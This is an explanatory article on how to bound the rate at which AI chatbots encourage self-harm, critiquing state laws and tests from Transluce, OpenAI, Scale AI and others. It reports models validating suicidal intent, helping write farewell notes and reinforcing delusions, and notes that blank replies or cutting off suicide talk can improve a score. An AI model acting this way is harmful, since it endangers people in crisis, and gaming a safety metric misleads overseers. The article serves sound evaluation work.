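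Those two counts wouldn't have given the failure rate either. Clinicians want a chatbot to ask a distressed user about suicidal thoughts, but a chatbot that asks has brought up suicide, so dividing the second count by the first would have penalised the more careful chatbots. The audits could have shown more if the auditors had received access to a random sample of conversations.

Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that both go further than California's by explicitly requiring operators to take steps against content that encourages self-harm. Both require operators to report the number of referrals and describe their procedures, as California's does, but neither requires them to count how often such content gets through.

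It is also unclear which chatbots the laws cover. California's definition includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Gluck notes that this may include general-purpose assistants. Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. A company might therefore have to report referrals for the same product in one state but not the other.

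To get a rate, a regulator could instead ask how many at-risk conversations the operator randomly sampled, how it found them, how many contained encouragement of self-harm under a published definition, and how many failures the judge probably missed. An operator that already monitors its service would have all of this information.

### Harmful replies and harm to people

All of these records show what a chatbot wrote, but not what happened to the person who read it. A novelist may be unaffected by a harmful reply. Someone else may come to harm after months of conversation without a single failure by the chatbot, for example because it took the place of friends who would have noticed that something was wrong. The Ash auditors likewise state that they evaluated the app's safety behaviour, not whether it helps its users get better.

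A chatbot's failure rate can also change separately from how its users fare. In September 2026, California passed further laws that limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A child who exchanges fewer messages will see fewer failures even if the rate per reply stays the same. A company could also lower the failure rate by having its chatbot immediately end every conversation about suicide, which might leave some users worse off.

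Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are a poor measure of a chatbot's failure rate. Many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already at risk, so a death after a conversation doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. Suppose the invented service has a million at-risk users in a year, and 1,000 of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote. That number would vary by about 30 from year to year by chance. If each of the 520 failures added 2 percentage points to one user's risk of dying, about ten more people would die, too few to detect in the annual total.

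A company could learn more by comparing users who happen to receive the new version during a staged release with those who still have the old one. It would have to follow both groups and ask about milder outcomes that are common enough to compare, such as whether users contacted a crisis line or told a friend. But at the claimed rate, only about 1 in 2,000 of those at-risk users would receive a reply encouraging self-harm in a year, so any difference between the groups would come almost entirely from differences in the two versions' thousands of ordinary replies.

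## What do the tests published so far support?

Few people outside the companies can examine records of real use, so the public evidence comes mostly from simulated conversations. The largest collection, which Transluce released on August 31, 2026, has more than 50,000 transcripts and over a million judging results. Transluce found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but to put a number on that for any one chatbot, a reader has to know how many of the transcripts and results apply to it.

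### 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users

If the conversations were split evenly among the 77 model variants, each would have about 650, so a variant with no failures would have a zero-failure bound of about 0.46%. For the invented service, that bound would allow up to 460 failures a week, compared with the ten the company claims.

The conversations also reuse the same 157 simulated users, so each user would talk to each variant about four times. If those four conversations always had the same outcome, there would be only 157 independent observations, and the bound would be about 1.9%. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the bound would be about 0.6% after adjusting for the design effect. Some of the 157 users have psychosis or mania rather than suicidal thoughts. If a third of them were suicidal, a clean record would cover about 217 conversations with 52 such users, and the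 bound would be between 1.4% and 5.6%, depending on that correlation.

A chatbot that fails in 1 of 1,000 at-risk conversations, ten times the company's limit, would have no failures in 650 such conversations 52% of the time. If all 77 variants failed at that rate, about 40 would show no failures by luck, so ranking the variants on this behaviour would mean very little. Pooling the results doesn't solve this problem. Even with no failures in all 50,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 16,700, but it would describe an average of 77 variants that no user talks to, and testing more variants doesn't increase the number of users in the test.

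Newer models also occasionally helped to write farewell notes, which counts as encouragement under any definition that includes helping. A single failure in 650 conversations would raise the upper bound on a variant's failure rate to 0.73%. Fiction is harder to classify. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios about a friend who had shared fiction, written with Claude, about the friend's own suicide, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A company that counts such stories as encouragement would get a much worse result from the same transcripts than one that doesn't.

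The result is more reassuring than the bounds suggest, for two reasons. Many of the simulated users were difficult edge cases, so failures may well be rarer in ordinary use. The test could also detect at least a related fault. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of simulated conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. The older models therefore serve as a positive control, which most red-team tests lack. The evidence that chatbots have improved is much stronger than the evidence for any particular failure rate.

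OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the study by scanning their users' chats and sending Transluce anonymised patterns. This made the simulated users more realistic, but Transluce had to rely on what the scans picked up. Transluce has published a template of its legal agreements with both companies and Google DeepMind, and a disclosure of its working conditions that follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

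The finding that apps were no safer, apart from their crisis banners, applies only to current products. Transluce could test older models only through the API because developers have withdrawn them from their apps. GPT-4o may have behaved differently in ChatGPT, so the improvement since then could be larger or smaller than it looks.

### OpenAI's hard cases

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 was 91% compliant on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also reported reliability of over 95% in a set of long conversations.

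If 90 of 1,000 conversations fell short, the upper bound on the true rate for such conversations is about 11%. Encouraging self-harm presumably counts as falling short, so the same bound applies to the rate of encouragement in such conversations, provided that the grader recognises it.

System cards, in which developers describe a model's safety tests, come closer to measuring how often a chatbot encourages self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the model avoided output that company policy forbids. The figures below are 100% minus those rates, or how often the model produced forbidden output.

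| Test set | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, user's intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Self-harm, with images | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The addendum does not give the number of test cases or any confidence intervals. The 11% in the second set would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18% if the set had 100 cases, or up to about 13% if it had 1,000.

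These error rates don't represent average traffic either, because OpenAI built the text-only sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. This selection also makes progress look larger than it is. A model that fails a case at random may pass it on a second try, so scores on a set of past failures would improve somewhat even if nobody had changed the model.

Still, results on hard cases can count against a claim. If a kind of message makes up a share *s* of at-risk conversations and the chatbot fails on a share *h* of them, then

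overall failure rate ≥ *s* × *h*

With *h* at 11%, messages as hard as those in the instructions set would push the rate of encouragement above a limit of 1 in 10,000 if they made up more than about 1 in 1,100 at-risk conversations. OpenAI hasn't published that share. The calculation assumes all forbidden output in this set would count as encouragement.

OpenAI's later announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives only relative improvements. It reports that an update raised safe responses by 50% in long conversations where suicide or self-harm risk emerged gradually. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39%.

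OpenAI doesn't say how often the model gave the intended response before the update. If the 50% increase in long conversations was relative, the starting share was at most two thirds, because a share can't exceed 100%. It might have risen from 66% to 99%, or from 20% to 30%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting share was at most half. The announcement gives only one sample size, more than 4,000 evaluations. Those evaluations measured the quality of "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, not replies to people at risk.

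Outside tests that start every conversation without any history can't show how ChatGPT treats a user whose earlier conversations have left such a note.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It is designed to cover subjects such as everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. That makes it more useful for judging general advice, but failures with suicidal users would count for less in a score averaged over all these conversations.

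### Scores for the help a chatbot offers

In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published much less favourable results. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Clinicians also approved an average of about ten criteria for each conversation and weighted them by importance. Three judge models decided which criteria each reply met.

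The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, its reply lacked at least one step that the clinicians had specified for getting the user help, such as naming a particular crisis service.

TIME reported the study under the headline *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). The study and Transluce's count different things, so the headline need not contradict Transluce's finding. A reply that recognises the danger and urges the user to call a friend, but leaves out the crisis line, can fail a DistressBench criterion without endorsing suicide. Rein and colleagues read 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help.

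The score therefore neither supports nor refutes a claim about encouragement. It is also uncertain how well the score reflects good care. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians which replies they would send. Those replies met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for the others, but the clinicians hardly agreed with one another on which replies to send.

One of the seven groups of criteria comes close to testing for encouragement of self-harm. It requires a reply to contain no dangerous, illegal or harmful suggestion, and the median model met 94.5% of these criteria by weight. The other 5.5% includes harmful suggestions of every kind, and the conversations also cover anger, grief and eating disorders, so it isn't a rate of encouraging self-harm. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on about 16% of these criteria, nearly three times the median model's failure rate.

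When the judges scored the ideal answers written by clinicians, those answers lost 1.3% of the total weight. A test that marks down ideal answers by that much can't confirm a failure rate of 0.01%. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, the top score has a margin of error of 0.93 percentage points, which is small enough to separate it from the second-best model's score but is 93 times the failure rate the company claims.

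Someone could go back through the replies and count only those that encourage self-harm. If a model had none in the 718 conversations, the upper bound on its rate of encouragement would be about 0.42%. This counts each conversation once, although every model went through the set three times. Only 40 of the conversations are about planning or preparing for suicide, so the bound for that group would be about 7%.

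The recount would have to include every reply, because the judges scored only the last one in multi-turn conversations. Nearly all of these conversations have three user messages, so a chatbot could encourage self-harm in its first or second reply without lowering its score. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so they didn't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

DistressBench also shows that a chatbot can avoid encouraging self-harm by failing to answer. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% for conversations with escalating distress and 0.8% for those about suicide planning. Rein and colleagues scored the blanks as zero, but a test that counted only encouragement would pass them all, even though a person in crisis would have received no answer. The researchers tested the model through a developer connection and note that the consumer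 app may not have the same filter.

Results were worse in longer conversations. Red-teamers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and 18 contained at least one violation. The violation categories included justifying suicide, but also fostering dependence and reinforcing delusions. In some transcripts the model validated suicidal intent, so it can't be said that this model never encourages self-harm. But 18 out of 20 isn't the rate at which users would encounter violations.

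VERA-MH also mainly scores the help a chatbot offers. Belli and colleagues used it to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Of its five dimensions, only the one about the limits of AI covers glamorising suicide and giving harmful content. On that dimension, a chatbot that diagnoses the user or encourages reliance on AI instead of people gets the same worst rating as one that glamorises suicide, so the published ratings don't show how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

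The judge's answers to individual questions would be more useful because they show which fault led to each rating. However, the judge stops at the first fault it finds in each dimension, so it may miss others. The recommended test has two conversations with each of 100 invented users, ten of whom have no suicide risk. If a recount found no encouragement in the other 180 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of encouragement would be 1.7%, or 3.3% if each user, rather than each conversation, counted as one independent observation.

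Belli and colleagues estimate the cost of testing at around $220 per provider. At the same rate, 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But with only 100 invented users, each would have to appear in 300 conversations, and most of the extra conversations would add little evidence.

### The developers' replies and the critics' case

OpenAI told Axios that Transluce's evaluation "shows encouraging progress", and Google said that Gemini "continues to improve". Anthropic welcomed the study for showing where its safeguards work and where they could be better, and pointed to its classifiers for recognising signs of crisis. Transluce's results support the claim of progress, but none of the three statements gives a failure rate.

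Harmful replies were common in some tests, but results can differ widely even for a single model, such as GPT-5.2. Mpathic, a company that tests AI with clinicians, ran 300 role plays about suicide of 10 to 15 turns each and concluded that GPT-5.2 "stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses", according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). By contrast, MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time.

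Slingshot, which makes the rival app Ash, ran the second test and reported 6% for its own product. All the chatbots did well on direct questions about suicide. The 42% came from subtler prompts on suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Slingshot had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the figure combines three subjects. But the results of the two tests could both be accurate, because they used different prompts and definitions of harm.

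The 42% doesn't represent ordinary use either. But if the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 42% of at-risk conversations that contained prompts like these, it would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 once they made up more than 1 in 4,200 at-risk conversations. To defend its claim, a company would have to show that its users hardly ever write this way, or that its chatbot now handles such messages far better. Mpathic's 300 role plays couldn't show either. Even with no failures, they would give an upper bound of only 1% on the failure rate.

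An academic audit by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and coauthors (2026) used more separate messages than any of these tests. It graded five models' replies to 2,046 messages from people in crisis, on a scale from harmful to fully appropriate. If a model gave no harmful replies to that many independent messages, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies would be about 0.15%, or 1 in 680. Some models had very low rates, while others had markedly higher ones. The preprint, *Between Help and Harm* (2025), found inappropriate or harmful replies especially often for self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

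Other critics judge the product as a whole. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such a rating can be right even if encouragement is very rare, because a parent may reasonably object to a chatbot that misses warning signs or keeps a child from talking to anyone else. But the rating doesn't show how often the chatbot encourages self-harm. The headline results of SAFE-Teen, SIM-VAIL and the Ash audit don't show this either, because they combine encouragement with other faults or leave it out.

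### The strongest limit each test could support

The limits below are at 95% confidence and assume that the judge missed nothing. Except in the OpenAI rows, they also assume that the test would have found no cases for the model if it had counted only encouragement of self-harm. Each limit applies only to conversations like those in the test.

| Study | Event counted | Cases per model | Highest rate of encouragement still possible |
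|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Endorsing or facilitating suicide, among 14 behaviours | About 650 conversations with 157 simulated users | 0.5%, or 2% if only users are independent |
| OpenAI's October 2025 compliance test | Any departure from desired behaviour | More than 1,000 hard conversations | 11% |
| OpenAI's system card addendum | Forbidden output about self-harm | Not stated | No limit can be calculated |
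| OpenAI's May 2026 update | Intended safe responses | Not stated | No limit can be calculated |
| Rein and colleagues | Clinicians' criteria met | 718 conversations, three runs each | 0.4% |
| Belli and colleagues | Ratings on five dimensions | 180 conversations with 90 at-risk invented users | 1.7%, or 3.3% if only users are independent |
| Mpathic, as reported by Axios | Safety and helpfulness | 300 role plays | 1% |
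| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | Replies graded from harmful to fully appropriate | 2,046 single messages | 0.15% |
| The invented company's claim | Encouragement | 30,000 at-risk conversations needed | 0.01% |
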